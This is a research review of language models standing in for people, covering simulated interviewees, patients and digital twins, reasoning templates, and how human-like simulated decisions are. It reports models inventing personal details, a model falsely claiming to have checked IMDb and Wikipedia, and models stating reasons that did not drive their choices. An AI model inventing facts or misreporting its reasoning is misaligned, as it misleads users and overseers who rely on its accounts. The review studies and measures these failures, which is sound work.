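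Ye and colleagues gave the extracting model opposite instructions for handling missing evidence in the decision procedure section. In the shallowest prompt, they told it to "say so explicitly rather than fabricating an answer". In the deepest, they told it to "Infer aggressively but always state your reasoning chain". Accuracy was similar with both, so the extra guessing had no measurable benefit. They did not count fabricated details, but a profile that marks its gaps is easier to check, which seems reason enough to prefer the cautious instruction.

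A personal record can omit facts, so one that never mentions a dog does not show that the person has none. Under the pricing rule that Deng and colleagues' program produced, the lack of any mention of pets, diet, medical needs or alcohol establishes nothing about them, and an unknown need for a product should count neither for nor against buying it.

Simulated interviews encourage invention more than multiple-choice surveys do, because the model has to tell a story. In *'Simulacrum of Stories'*, Kapania, Agnew and colleagues (2024) had 19 researchers repeat interviews from their own studies with GPT-4-turbo in place of the participants. The standard prompt included instructions to be detailed and to share "lived experiences and anecdotes". The model had no experiences to share, and most personas were only a few facts long, so it could hardly follow these instructions without making things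 up. Its responses averaged 357 words.

At first, many researchers found the answers plausible and similar to what their participants had told them, but the problems became clearer over several questions. One researcher described a persona only as an applicant admitted to an Ivy League university. The model portrayed someone with ample resources, an early start on preparation and strong family support, none of which was in the prompt. When she specified a low-income Latina student from Texas, the answers portrayed the student's community mainly in terms of what it lacked. Another researcher supplied an extensive background, and the model largely repeated it. Richer personas left less room for invention here, but did not produce new insight.

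The same fault is easier to check in simulated patients, which trainees use to practise clinical interviews. In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), one simulated patient described past psychotherapy in one session and denied it in two others. The patient's profile did not mention psychotherapy, so it supported neither answer.

*PsyInterviewee* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a subtler example. A patient's profile recorded that she repeatedly checked her route, phone battery and emergency contacts before going out. The simulated patient added that when she was out late, a friend or relative stayed on the phone until she got home. This fits her character so well that an interviewer would have no reason to doubt it.

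Their remedy is to keep the facts in a store that the conversation can't change. The interviewer's manner may affect how much the patient reveals, but suggestions and earlier inventions never become facts, and a separate step checks each reply against the profile. Removing the protected store cut the factual grounding score from 3.57 to 1.55 out of 5. Consistency between replies fell only from 4.67 to 4.60, because a patient can stick to an invented story. Language models gave these scores, and no mental health expert reviewed them.

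A profile with labelled fields makes gaps easier to recognize. The simulated patient in *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) looks up the relevant field and replies that the information is unknown if the profile does not contain it. Three people checked 265 replies and found that 0.75%, or about two, contradicted the profile. That count may not include harmless-looking additions such as the phone calls. *MentalHospital* (2026) found that retrieving only the relevant parts of a patient's record reduced hallucination.

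This approach suits facts better than opinions, which a twin is meant to predict. Errors are also easiest to find in facts about a person's life. In Li and colleagues' study of public figures, roughly 16% to 23% of answers about people's demographics and roles contradicted the record, compared with under 3.5% of answers about their motives and values. A twin could therefore answer "not recorded" when asked where the person went to school, and still estimate the person's view of school fees.

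Some tests discourage this honesty. Kim, Im and colleagues (2026), in *PICon*, put 50 linked questions to simulated people from eight sources, including Twin-2K-500, and to 63 real people. No source matched the real people's overall consistency. But the score for internal consistency combines two shares, the answers that are substantive (C) and the answers that do not contradict earlier ones (N):

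score = 2CN ÷ (C + N)

An answer of "I don't know" counts as evasive, so a twin that gives it on half the questions and never contradicts itself scores 0.67. A twin that answers every question but contradicts itself a tenth of the time scores 0.95, even if it made up most of its biography.

People may not notice when a model invents details. In *Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 21 researchers practised on simulated interviewees before meeting real ones. They struggled to tell an unfamiliar insight from a model error, and some risked dismissing unexpected details because a model had produced them. The real interviews that follow a rehearsal can still correct such mistakes.

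## Whether structured reasoning templates reduce errors

Marking the gaps in a record helps only if the model takes them into account when it answers. A reasoning template is meant to ensure this by making the model complete fixed steps before answering, such as quoting the relevant passages and noting what is missing. In the most relevant comparisons, templates raised scores by about three to eight percentage points over free-form chain of thought. But badly designed templates lower accuracy, and a neatly completed template can make the remaining errors harder to notice.

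### How a template differs from other reasoning

With free chain of thought, the user asks the model to reason but doesn't specify what the reasoning should contain. The request can be as short as "Let's think step by step" or include worked examples to imitate. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this prompting from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before an answer without being asked. Developers train these models partly by rewarding correct final answers, which a simple program can check in subjects like mathematics.

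With a template, the builder rather than the model decides which questions the model must answer and in what order. *Attentive Reasoning Queries* (Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz, 2025) gives the example of choosing a restaurant for a group. Before recommending one, the model has to write down the group's constraints, list the restaurants that are open and within range, and judge how well each menu fits. The questions are field names in JSON, a text format that programs can read, so a person or a script can find the field where the reasoning went wrong.

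The main argument for this design is that whatever a model writes becomes part of its input, so copying out a rule or passage moves it from the middle of a long text to just before the answer, where models tend to use it better. Free reasoning can have the opposite effect. Zhang, Tian and Zhang (2025), in *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models*, argue that a growing chain of thought buries the original prompt and its own key steps. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) measured how much attention models paid to the constraints in a prompt. When reasoning had made a model worse at following the constraints, it generally paid less attention to them while writing the answer. Karov and colleagues suspect that restating instructions strengthens attention to them, but did not test this.

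A reasoning model given a template may do its own reasoning first and fill in the template afterwards. It could then be using the template only to justify a conclusion it had already reached.

### A template applied to a long record

Suppose a housing association has to replace the lift in a block of flats. Mr Okafor, who lives on the fourth floor, is in hospital and too ill to ask. The association wants to know whether he would accept a ground-floor flat for three months, and his file runs to 300 pages. A model might complete a template like this:

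Suppose a model using a structured reasoning template is asked whether Mr Okafor would accept a ground-floor flat for three months while the lift is out of use. It first quotes two passages from his file, his letter on page 41 ("Since the operation I can't manage the stairs.") and a visit note on page 87 ("Keeps a cat."). It then labels his difficulty with stairs as direct, his willingness to move as inferred from the letter, and whether he could bring the cat as absent. It answers that he would probably accept, because he wrote that he can't manage the stairs, and that the file does not show whether he could bring his cat. Finally, it confirms that both quotations match the file and that the answer adds nothing to what it has listed.

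Each step guards against a different error. "Direct" means the record states the fact, "inferred" means the record supports it without stating it, and "absent" means the record gives no support either way. If the willingness to move had also been "absent", the model should have abstained.

| Step | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | An answer to a different question | A misreading that the restatement repeats |
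| Quote the passages | An invented or altered quotation | A relevant passage that the model overlooked |
| Mark each point | A guess presented as a recorded fact | A weak inference marked as direct |
| Answer from the marked points | An added detail | A poor inference from genuine quotations |
| Check or abstain | A conflict between the answer and the quotations | An error that the check repeats |

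The quotations are the easiest part to verify because a script can search the file for the exact words. But a genuine quotation can still mislead. Mr Okafor may have recovered since he wrote the letter, and the search would not detect that.

An overlooked passage is more serious. Suppose page 212 contains a note of a phone call in which Mr Okafor said he would rather be carried upstairs than leave the flat where his wife died, and the model misses it. Every quotation in the completed template is genuine and every label is defensible, but the prediction is probably wrong. The later steps can't recover the note because they use only the list of passages. A second search for signs that he would refuse to move might find it.

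Models can miss relevant passages in long inputs. In one quiz by Ebrahimzadeh and Salili, GPT-5 mini found none of ten facts clustered around the middle of a text that filled its context, but found all ten when they were concentrated near the two ends. The risk also grows with the number of passages an answer depends on. If a model finds each relevant passage 90% of the time and misses are independent, it will find all three passages needed for an answer only about 73% of the time.

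### Comparisons with free reasoning and direct answers

Karov and colleagues tested templates on 87 customer-service scenarios. GPT-4o had to follow rules set by a business, such as offering a two-for-one pizza deal once and never recommending pineapple. It also had to avoid offering services that its instructions did not mention, such as pizza pickup. Each scenario ran five times with each method, and a language model judged most of the responses.

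| | Direct answer | Free chain of thought | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which rules apply (22 scenarios) | 70.4% | 80.9% | 84.2% |
| Handling the whole exchange (65 scenarios) | 85.3% | 87.8% | 92.2% |
| All 87 scenarios | 81.5% | 86.1% | 90.2% |

The template cut failures by about 30% compared with free reasoning, though the difference is fewer than four of the 87 scenarios. Most of the scenarios that the model passed only with the template either required it to decide whether to apply a rule again or tested whether it would offer invented facts or services. The second kind is more relevant to stand-ins.

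The comparison gave the template one advantage, because its examples showed completed reasoning while the other prompts' examples showed only the final response. Karov and colleagues work for the company that makes the software they tested. They recommend further tests on conversations not used to develop the templates.

The template used fewer output tokens than free reasoning for choosing which rules applied, averaging 289 compared with 405. It used more for writing messages (596 compared with 330) and for deciding which external tools to use (550 compared with 180).

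*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an older method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in it, answers those questions and then revises the draft. The experiments used Llama 65B, a model far weaker than current ones. In short biographies, the method raised the share of supported facts from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts per biography fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Multiplying these averages suggests that false facts per biography fell by about half, from 7.3 to 3.5, while correct facts fell by only about 0.5.

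The method worked because the model was more accurate when it answered separate questions than when it drafted a list. When it listed, for example, politicians born in Boston, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions about those names correctly. The checks were more effective when the draft was left out of the model's input, because otherwise the model tended to repeat what it had written. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. In a few examples, ChatGPT tended to confirm the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true. For Mr Okafor's file, this suggests putting the check in a separate request, worded as "What does he write about the stairs?" so that it does not suggest the answer.

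Llama could check its answers only against its own memory, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model without outside data may confirm its own mistakes. A personal record gives a model something better to check against. Step-by-step reasoning alone did not help in the 2023 tests. On the lists of people, prompting Llama 2 to reason this way raised the average number of wrong names from 3.93 to 8.92.

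*When Thoughts Meet Facts* (Jeong, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning templates on questions that required models to connect several facts from document collections of up to 128,000 tokens. A language model turned 50 solved questions from each dataset into short, reusable templates. One template has the model identify a company from its description, find the city of its headquarters and then recall that city's famous buildings. A feedback procedure then revised or removed the templates that performed badly. For each new question, the model received all the templates and could combine those that seemed relevant.

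The table shows average scores on four sets of questions. The score for the housing law set is the percentage of correct answers. For the other three, it measures how much the answer's wording overlaps with the correct answer's.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 38.8 | 38.0 | 41.8 |
| Documents | 54.2 | 56.7 | 52.5 |
| Documents and "step by step" | 56.3 | 57.6 | 54.8 |
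| Documents and templates | 64.0 | 61.7 | 57.9 |

The templates raised the scores of all three models, and by more than the general instruction to reason did. Templates written by one model also helped another. On one set of questions, Claude scored 63.9 with the documents alone, 73.3 with its own templates, and 70 to 71 with templates written by Gemini or GPT-4.1. Part of the gain may come from the solved questions, which showed what kinds of problem to expect. The scores also do not count fabricated answers separately. Telling a model to recall famous buildings is harmless in general-knowledge questions, but telling it to "recall what such people usually want" in a template for a personal record would encourage it to make up details.

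In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) tested looser instructions modelled on how experienced people decide under uncertainty. In one prompt, they told the model to judge whether a situation was familiar and then imagine how a course of action would turn out. In the other, they told it to form a first explanation and revise it as more information came in. They gave ten ChatGPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2, 45 descriptions of real patients' symptoms and had them advise emergency care, non-emergency care or self-care. Each model answered each case ten times with each prompt.

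Accuracy rose from 63.3% with a plain prompt to 67.6% and 66.7% with the two reasoning prompts. Almost all of the gain came from the 13 patients who could safely have looked after themselves, for whom accuracy rose from 13.4% to 29.8% and 24.6%. With the plain prompt, the models sent nearly everyone to a doctor. The reasoning prompts may therefore have worked by making the models less cautious. The study included only two emergencies, so it could hardly detect whether that was dangerous. It also did not test a prompt with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, so it cannot show that the gain came from the borrowed decision strategies.

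A small workshop study provides only early evidence on whether structured prompts reduce errors. In *Step-By-Step Reasoning with Meta Cognitive Prompts to Reduce Contextual Hallucination*, Miki and Vincent (2025) had a model write outreach emails using either a general instruction or a prompt to plan the content and then adjust the tone. Two people rated 180 emails. For most qualities, they gave higher scores to the emails written with the planning prompt and agreed more closely with each other. Miki and Vincent interpret this agreement as a sign of fewer hallucinations, but two raters can agree about an email while both overlook an invented claim.

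### Current models and the cost of a form

The general instruction to think step by step has become much less useful with reasoning models. In *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models*, Salah and Muneer (2026) tested Grok-4.1 on 39 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. They varied the temperature, switched the built-in reasoning on or off, and either included or left out "Solve this step by step". The model answered correctly in 23 of 312 attempts with reasoning off and 172 of 312 with it on. With reasoning on, the instruction made almost no difference, as the model got 85 of 156 attempts right with it and 87 of 156 without. They also cite a report by Meincke and colleagues that found minimal benefit from such prompts in reasoning models.

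Worked examples can make a model less accurate. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024 on school mathematics. Mathstral, a model trained for mathematical reasoning, solved 83.8% of the problems without any examples, but at most 74.2% when the prompt included worked solutions written by people. Pushkin and colleagues think that imitating the style and format of those solutions distracted the model from the problem. But the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B improved with guidance, from 67.3% to 81.4% when the prompt added only "Let's think step by step".

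Mathematics is also the kind of task on which chain of thought helps most. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a review by Sprague and colleagues of more than 100 papers, in which direct answers did about as well as chain of thought in several settings. Reading a personal record depends more on finding evidence than on long calculation, so the gains and losses in mathematics may not carry over.

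Requiring a model to fill in a template can itself lower accuracy. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) compared free reasoning with several ways of requiring structured output. In one comparison, accuracy was 60% with free reasoning and 34% when the prompt demanded a detailed JSON structure. Requiring valid JSON without specifying the fields lowered accuracy by nine points, a difference that chance could explain. Accuracy was lowest, at 10%, when the model had to submit its answer as the input to a software function, and it filled in the required values without writing out any reasoning. Structured output generally lowered accuracy more for weaker models. In another comparison, JSON lowered accuracy by 28 points for GPT-4o-mini and by 12 for GPT-4o.

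The successful customer-service templates were also in JSON, so the format alone cannot explain the difference. One likely reason is the order of the fields. A model writes from beginning to end, so if the answer field comes first, the later fields cannot influence it. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) found that an instruction to state the conclusion first undid the benefit of a reasoning template. In the housing example, the answer should therefore come after the passages and their labels. If the housing officer would prefer to read the answer first, a script can rearrange the fields afterwards.

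A template can help even a recent model when its usual approach is poor. *The Format Tax* (2026) describes a few exceptions to the usual loss in performance from structured output. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok-4.1-fast did between 4% and 13% better on logic puzzles with structured formats. Without these formats, the models sometimes began by filling in a table before they had worked through the clues, and their early mistakes led to others. A required reasoning field prevented this. A template might also help with a long file if the model would otherwise decide after the first relevant passage.

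Both results concern puzzles and problems with definite answers. To learn whether a template reduces fabrication when a model answers from personal records, a builder has to compare it with the same model's ordinary reasoning, on questions about facts the records contain and facts they don't, and count needless abstentions. If the stand-in is a digital twin, the builder must also test whether its predictions match the person's answers, since a template that improves factual accuracy may leave the predictions unchanged or make them worse.

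### Fewer errors can be harder to find

A lower error rate does not guarantee that fewer errors reach the user. Suppose a model gives 20 wrong answers out of 100 and a reviewer catches 15, leaving five. A template reduces the wrong answers to 12, but they now come with page numbers and orderly reasons, and the reviewer catches only half, leaving six.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in automatic hallucination detectors. Some of these detectors use the probability that a model assigns to its answer, some use the model's own rating of its certainty, and others compare several answers to the same question. Cheng and colleagues tested eight detectors on four open models with three kinds of step-by-step prompt. The prompts usually made the models more accurate.

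On a set of science questions, chain of thought raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7%, but the probability of the chosen option became a poorer guide to whether that option was right. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the right one had the higher probability 86% of the time without chain of thought and 77% with it. The model had become more confident in its wrong answers too. Error detection got worse in 440 of the 768 combinations in the main experiment, or 57%.

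In one example, step-by-step prompting raised a model's stated certainty in a wrong answer about an actor's first film from 0.2 to 1.0. The response mentioned relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, although the model had looked nothing up. Detectors that compared repeated answers were less affected, because some of the repetitions gave the correct film. Someone building a stand-in could similarly run the template several times and compare the passages the model selects, though this would not reveal a passage that the model always overlooks.

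Cheng and colleagues tested software, mostly on small models, and did not measure what human readers notice. Wang, Yu and colleagues think people face the same problem, because reasoning models give more structured and persuasive answers, which makes their hallucinations look more credible. Their survey covers work up to June 2025, and several of the studies in it found that reasoning models hallucinated more than other models and had more trouble declining unanswerable questions. Newer models may do better, but a long chain of reasoning does not prove that the model has identified a gap.

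A template gives the reader something to check, which free reasoning often does not. The housing officer can open page 41 and read the letter. This protects against errors only if someone checks, and if the quotation includes enough of the surrounding text to show who wrote it and when.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Even when the answer is right and the quotations are genuine, the stated reason may not be what produced the answer. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) tested this on simple choices. In one version, a model chose between two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients could keep taking it. Neither drug was better on all four attributes, so every choice involved a trade-off. After choosing, the model named the attribute that had mattered most.

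To find out what had actually driven the choices, Freedman and Toni fitted a statistical model to hundreds of earlier decisions:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

Here p is the probability of choosing drug A, d_f is A's advantage over B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight that attribute had in the language model's choices. The attribute whose product β_f d_f most favours the chosen drug probably drove the choice. Suppose safety has a weight of 2 and efficacy a weight of 1.5, and A is one level safer and two levels more effective than B. Efficacy then contributes 3 and safety 2, so a model that chose A and named safety would probably have given the wrong reason.

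Across four model families and three subjects, the formula predicted 80.4% of new choices, so the models were not choosing at random. But the attribute they named matched the one that had probably driven the choice only 61.0% of the time. Some mismatches occurred when two attributes contributed almost equally. The mismatch rate fell from 42% in the closest quarter of cases to 11% in the clearest quarter. Switching on reasoning, or using a version trained for it, improved the match for three of the four families and worsened it for the fourth.

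Freedman and Toni removed information from 314 cases in which a model's stated reason differed from the likely driver of its choice. Removing the likely driver changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the stated reason changed it 36.0% of the time. The stated reasons therefore had some connection to the choices, but a weaker one than the likely drivers. The models gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a good template requires the evidence first, so the evidence can influence the answer, although it may not.

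A builder can run the same kind of test on a template. Suppose the model predicts that Mr Okafor would accept the flat and cites his letter about the stairs. The builder can delete the letter and ask again. If the prediction stays the same and the model now cites his age, the letter probably had little effect on the first prediction. The test is imperfect, since either of two passages could be enough to support the answer, but it reveals more than asking the model whether it used the letter.

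A digital twin's reasons may also differ from those of the person it models. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining why the person made it. A system could do the first two without the third by predicting a choice from general patterns and then attaching a sensible reason. Even an accurate account of the model's own computation might not describe how the person decided.

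Wang suggests comparing a model's account with rationales written after the fact for the same choices. If those rationales are just as convincing and predict just as well, then neither quality is evidence that the model has identified the person's reasons. People's own accounts are also imperfect. In some experiments, participants gave convincing reasons for choices that researchers had secretly switched. But Mr Okafor can at least correct a wrong account once he is well enough. He might confirm that he would have accepted the flat, but explain that he wanted to be near the garden and that the stairs had nothing to do with it.

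## Choices, games and the effect of reasoning on human likeness

Reasoning that helps a language model answer correctly from a record could make it worse at imitating a person, because people often don't make the best decision. For example, a supermarket chain might simulate its branch managers before changing how it pays them. If real managers order too little bread after a slow day, but the simulated ones always order the most profitable amount, the simulation won't show the problem the chain needs to find.

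A language model standing in for people has to reproduce both their typical mistakes and the variation in their choices, between people and from one occasion to the next. An auction's price depends on its highest bidders, so a simulation with the right average bid but too little spread would predict the wrong price. The model also has to reproduce how people learn from results, sometimes badly, as when a manager orders more only because yesterday's stock sold out.

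### Predicting gambles and inferring preferences

In a risky-choice task, people choose between gambles with stated prizes and probabilities. A gamble's expected value is the sum of its prizes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 50% chance of $10 has an expected value of $5. Always choosing the gamble with the higher expected value earns the most money on average, but people often choose differently. For example, they tend to take long shots at a large prize and to avoid risk when a gain is likely.

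In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' predictions reflect this. They used 9,831 problems in which at least 15 people had each chosen between two gambles. The models predicted which gamble a participant would choose, either directly or after writing a chain of thought. The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with people's choices and with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value.

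| | People's choices, direct | People's choices, chain of thought | Expected value, direct | Expected value, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

After reasoning, the stronger models predicted that people would choose far more rationally than they did. People's choices correlated with the expected-value rule at only 0.48. The pattern was similar when the models made the choices themselves. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o predict monkeys' choices instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to the human choices.

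Chain of thought made the models better at predicting which gamble was more popular. The correlation with people's choices rose for all four models, partly because the direct answers were poor. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, seemed to ignore the probabilities in some of its direct answers. But the average squared error also rose for three of the four models, from 0.137 to 0.160 for GPT-4-Turbo. With chain of thought, a model gave practically the same answer every time, so it predicted that everyone would choose a gamble that perhaps 70% of people chose.

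A second test ran in the opposite direction, from a choice to the preference behind it. If someone takes a bag containing only candy X over a bag containing candies A and B, that person probably likes X a great deal. In an earlier experiment by Jern and colleagues, people had ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each one suggested a liking for X. A standard rational model of this task assumes that a person picks option j with probability

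p(j) = exp(Uⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(Uₖ)

where U is the total value of an option's contents to that person. It then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the choice to the values. People's rankings correlated with the predictions of such a model at 0.98, so people reason about others as if others were nearly rational.

Here chain of thought made the models' rankings much more like people's. GPT-4o's rankings correlated with the human ones at 0.97 with chain of thought and 0.65 without it. When the items were electric shocks instead of candies, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.51. The models had mispredicted people's choices because of an assumption that people also make about each other. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is why simulated decisions look convincing to human readers. If so, asking judges whether a simulated choice seems human is a poor test of whether people would make it.

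### A game about other people's reasoning

Some failures have causes other than excessive rationality. In the 11-20 money request game, which Arad and Rubinstein introduced in 2012, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels. The obvious request is 20. A player who expects that should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the request suggests how many steps ahead the player has thought.

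Of the 108 students who played the original game, 32% asked for 17 and 30% for 18, but only 12% asked for 19 and 6% for 20. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, had eight models play it 1,000 times each. The leading models mostly chose 19 or 20, except for GPT-3.5, whose answers ranged over every level.

Those requests would have earned less than the typical student's because the models looked fewer steps ahead than people did. Against the students' actual choices, asking for 17 earns an average of 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels, while asking for 19 earns 19 + 0.06 × 20 = 20.2. Some models also misread the rules, with two Claude models assuming that the bonus went to the player who asked for one shekel more.

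Gao and colleagues then tried common ways of making the models more human-like. Chain of thought had very little effect on the largest models and did not make the smaller ones more human-like. Personas based on the demographics of 143 Americans did not help either. Changing the language of the prompt, or telling the model to play as a human or as a rational player, changed the answers even though the rules stayed the same. When the prompt included three worked examples, the models mostly gave numbers close to those in the examples. Giving GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 access to the original paper brought their answers closer to the students', but a clear difference remained.

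Only a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on the students' published choices and reasons produced a distribution of choices that did not differ significantly from theirs. This is weak evidence of human-like play, since the model had trained on the answers it was meant to match. Memorization may also explain why earlier studies found that models played a better-known game, which tests the same kind of reasoning, at least as well as people. The models could recite the rules of that game in 75% to 100% of attempts, but almost none could recite the rules of the 11-20 game.

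### Auctions, stock and repeated decisions

Both of these tasks involve single decisions. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025) studies decisions that people repeat and can learn from. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The seller can also set a reserve price, the least they will accept. If the two highest bids are 60 and 20, a reserve of 40 raises the price from 20 to 40, but a reserve of 70 prevents a sale.

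Each model simulated 40 sellers, each with a real participant's demographic profile. In each of 60 rounds, the sellers set a reserve price from 0 to 100 and then saw their profit.

| | Average reserve price | Standard deviation | Average profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27.3 | 23.3 | 32.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.4 | 8.4 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 18.2 | 7.6 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 16.1 | 11.7 | 33.0 |

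The models and the human sellers earned very similar profits but set prices differently, so profits alone would overstate how well the models imitated people. People's prices varied two to three times as much as the models'. People also kept raising their reserve price as the number of bidders grew, to nearly 40 with ten bidders, although in theory the best reserve does not depend on that number. The models' reserves levelled off between 20 and 26 once there were four bidders.

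Feng and colleagues compared three levels of guidance. The lowest used only the instructions that people had received, and the next added an instruction to seek or avoid risk. Telling the models to seek risk raised their prices, while telling them to avoid it changed little, which suggests that they were already cautious. Neither instruction produced the variety found among people.

At the highest level, the model saw a participant's first 30 rounds and played the other 30. The researchers measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's prices and the person's, which is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for no overlap. The gap was about 0.62 without guidance and 0.31 when the model had to copy the person's behaviour. It was 0.40 when the model could use the record but had to aim for profit, and also explaining the optimal strategy made no difference. To judge the 0.31,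 readers would need to know the gap for a simple program that draws prices at random from the person's first 30 rounds.

Even the copies were too regular. Entropy measures how varied a seller's prices are:

H = −Σ P(v) log₂ P(v)

P(v) is the share of rounds in which the seller chose price v, so someone who uses four prices equally often scores 2 bits. Three-quarters of the people scored at least 2 bits. Without guidance, the models rarely exceeded 1.2 bits, and copying a person roughly doubled the models' scores.

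The results were similar for the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders newspapers before knowing how many customers will come. If each paper costs c and sells for p, ordering q papers when demand is D earns

profit = p × min(q, D) − c × q

The best order is the quantity that demand will stay below with probability (p − c) ÷ p, where p is the price and c is the cost. If a paper costs $3 and sells for $12, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, the best order is 225 papers. People's orders varied from round to round and were often far from the best quantity, while the models' orders stayed close to it.

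### Right effects, wrong distributions

*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) seems to contradict these results. It used 11 models in place of people in nine operations management experiments, with tasks about stock, auctions, forecasting, queues and supply chains. The experiments tested 13 hypotheses about human behaviour. A model passed if it showed a significant effect in the same direction as people, at a stricter threshold than the human replications had used.

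Across all pairings of model and hypothesis, the models passed 99 of 143 tests. Llama-70B passed 12 of its 13, Qwen-72B 11, GPT-4 10 and Llama-3B only 4. In the newsvendor problem, nearly all the models ordered too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, as people do. But every model's distribution of answers differed clearly from the human one. In the high-profit condition, people's orders covered a wide range, while the models' orders clustered at a few values. With such a narrow spread, even a small bias can be statistically significant, as in the simulated psychology experiments, so a model can show the same bias as people without matching the distribution of their orders.

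A forecasting task shows that passing a test of human likeness can be weak evidence of human-like behavior. Participants predicted the next day's demand from past figures, and the researchers estimated how strongly they reacted to their latest error, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means correcting for it fully.

| | Stable market | Unstable market |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible reaction | 0 | 0.94 |
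| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Llama-70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Both models pass, because they react too much in the stable market and too little in the unstable one, as people do. But people were nearly optimal in the unstable market, while GPT-4 was far off. GPT-4 reacted less than people did in both markets, so it looked more rational than them in the stable market and less rational in the unstable one. A firm that used GPT-4 to simulate its forecasters would wrongly conclude that they respond much too slowly to a changing market.

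Zhang and colleagues also tested chain of thought on Llama-70B. Reasoning usually brought the distribution of answers closer to the human one, but made the match worse in the queueing and forecasting experiments. The largest gains, which approached 100%, mostly came at high temperatures, where the model without reasoning sometimes produced absurdly large or small numbers. Reasoning prevented such answers, which is useful but isn't evidence that the model reasoned as people do.

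People order more stock when they pay for it themselves than when customers pay in advance. In an experiment on this effect, chain-of-thought reasoning moved the model's average orders closer to the human ones, from 9.2 to 10.0 when the model paid and from 7.9 to 9.5 when customers did. It also weakened the effect, reducing the difference between the two conditions from about 1.3 to 0.5.

### Why reasoning helps in one task and hurts in another

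Written reasoning tends to move a model towards an answer it can calculate. Whether this makes the model more human-like depends on how close people come to that answer and on how the model would have answered without reasoning. Reasoning helps a model predict how people judge someone else's taste in candy, because their judgments come very close to the calculated answer. When people choose between gambles, they often depart from it, so reasoning makes the model's predictions too rational, although they can still be better than direct answers that ignore the probabilities.

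In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found a similar division when they studied training instead of prompts. Developers first train a base model to continue text, then post-train it into an assistant that follows instructions and gives answers people approve of. Shapira and colleagues compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions on more than 10,000 human decisions in bargaining, persuasion and other games with several rounds. The base models predicted the decisions better nearly ten times as often as the post-trained versions did.

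The post-trained models did better on games played once, lotteries and the opening round of the longer games. In later rounds, people reward and punish the other player for earlier moves. Textbook solutions describe opening moves fairly well but are poor at predicting how people respond when they feel cheated.

Reasoning can also fail because the model has misunderstood the situation. In a queueing experiment, a product is worth either $3.50 or nothing, with equal probability, and each period of waiting costs $1. When some buyers know the product's quality, a queue suggests that it is valuable, and an empty shop suggests that it is not. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, found that GPT-4o with ordinary chain of thought treated the queue only as a cost. It correctly calculated that the product was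 worth $1.75 on average, and bought only when the wait was one period.

One method prompts the model in two stages. The first, context formation, describes the whole design of the experiment, including the condition the simulated person is not in. The second, context navigation, describes how to think about the decision. In the queue experiment, the prompt told the model to start with a belief about quality, consider what it could observe and update the belief "with a mix of reasoning and intuition".

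With both stages, GPT-4o reproduced both human effects. When other buyers were informed, fewer uninformed buyers bought from an empty queue, and long waits deterred them less. With context formation alone, GPT-4o reproduced only the first effect. Even with both stages, the first effect was half the size of the smallest of three human estimates, and the second was nearly twice the largest.

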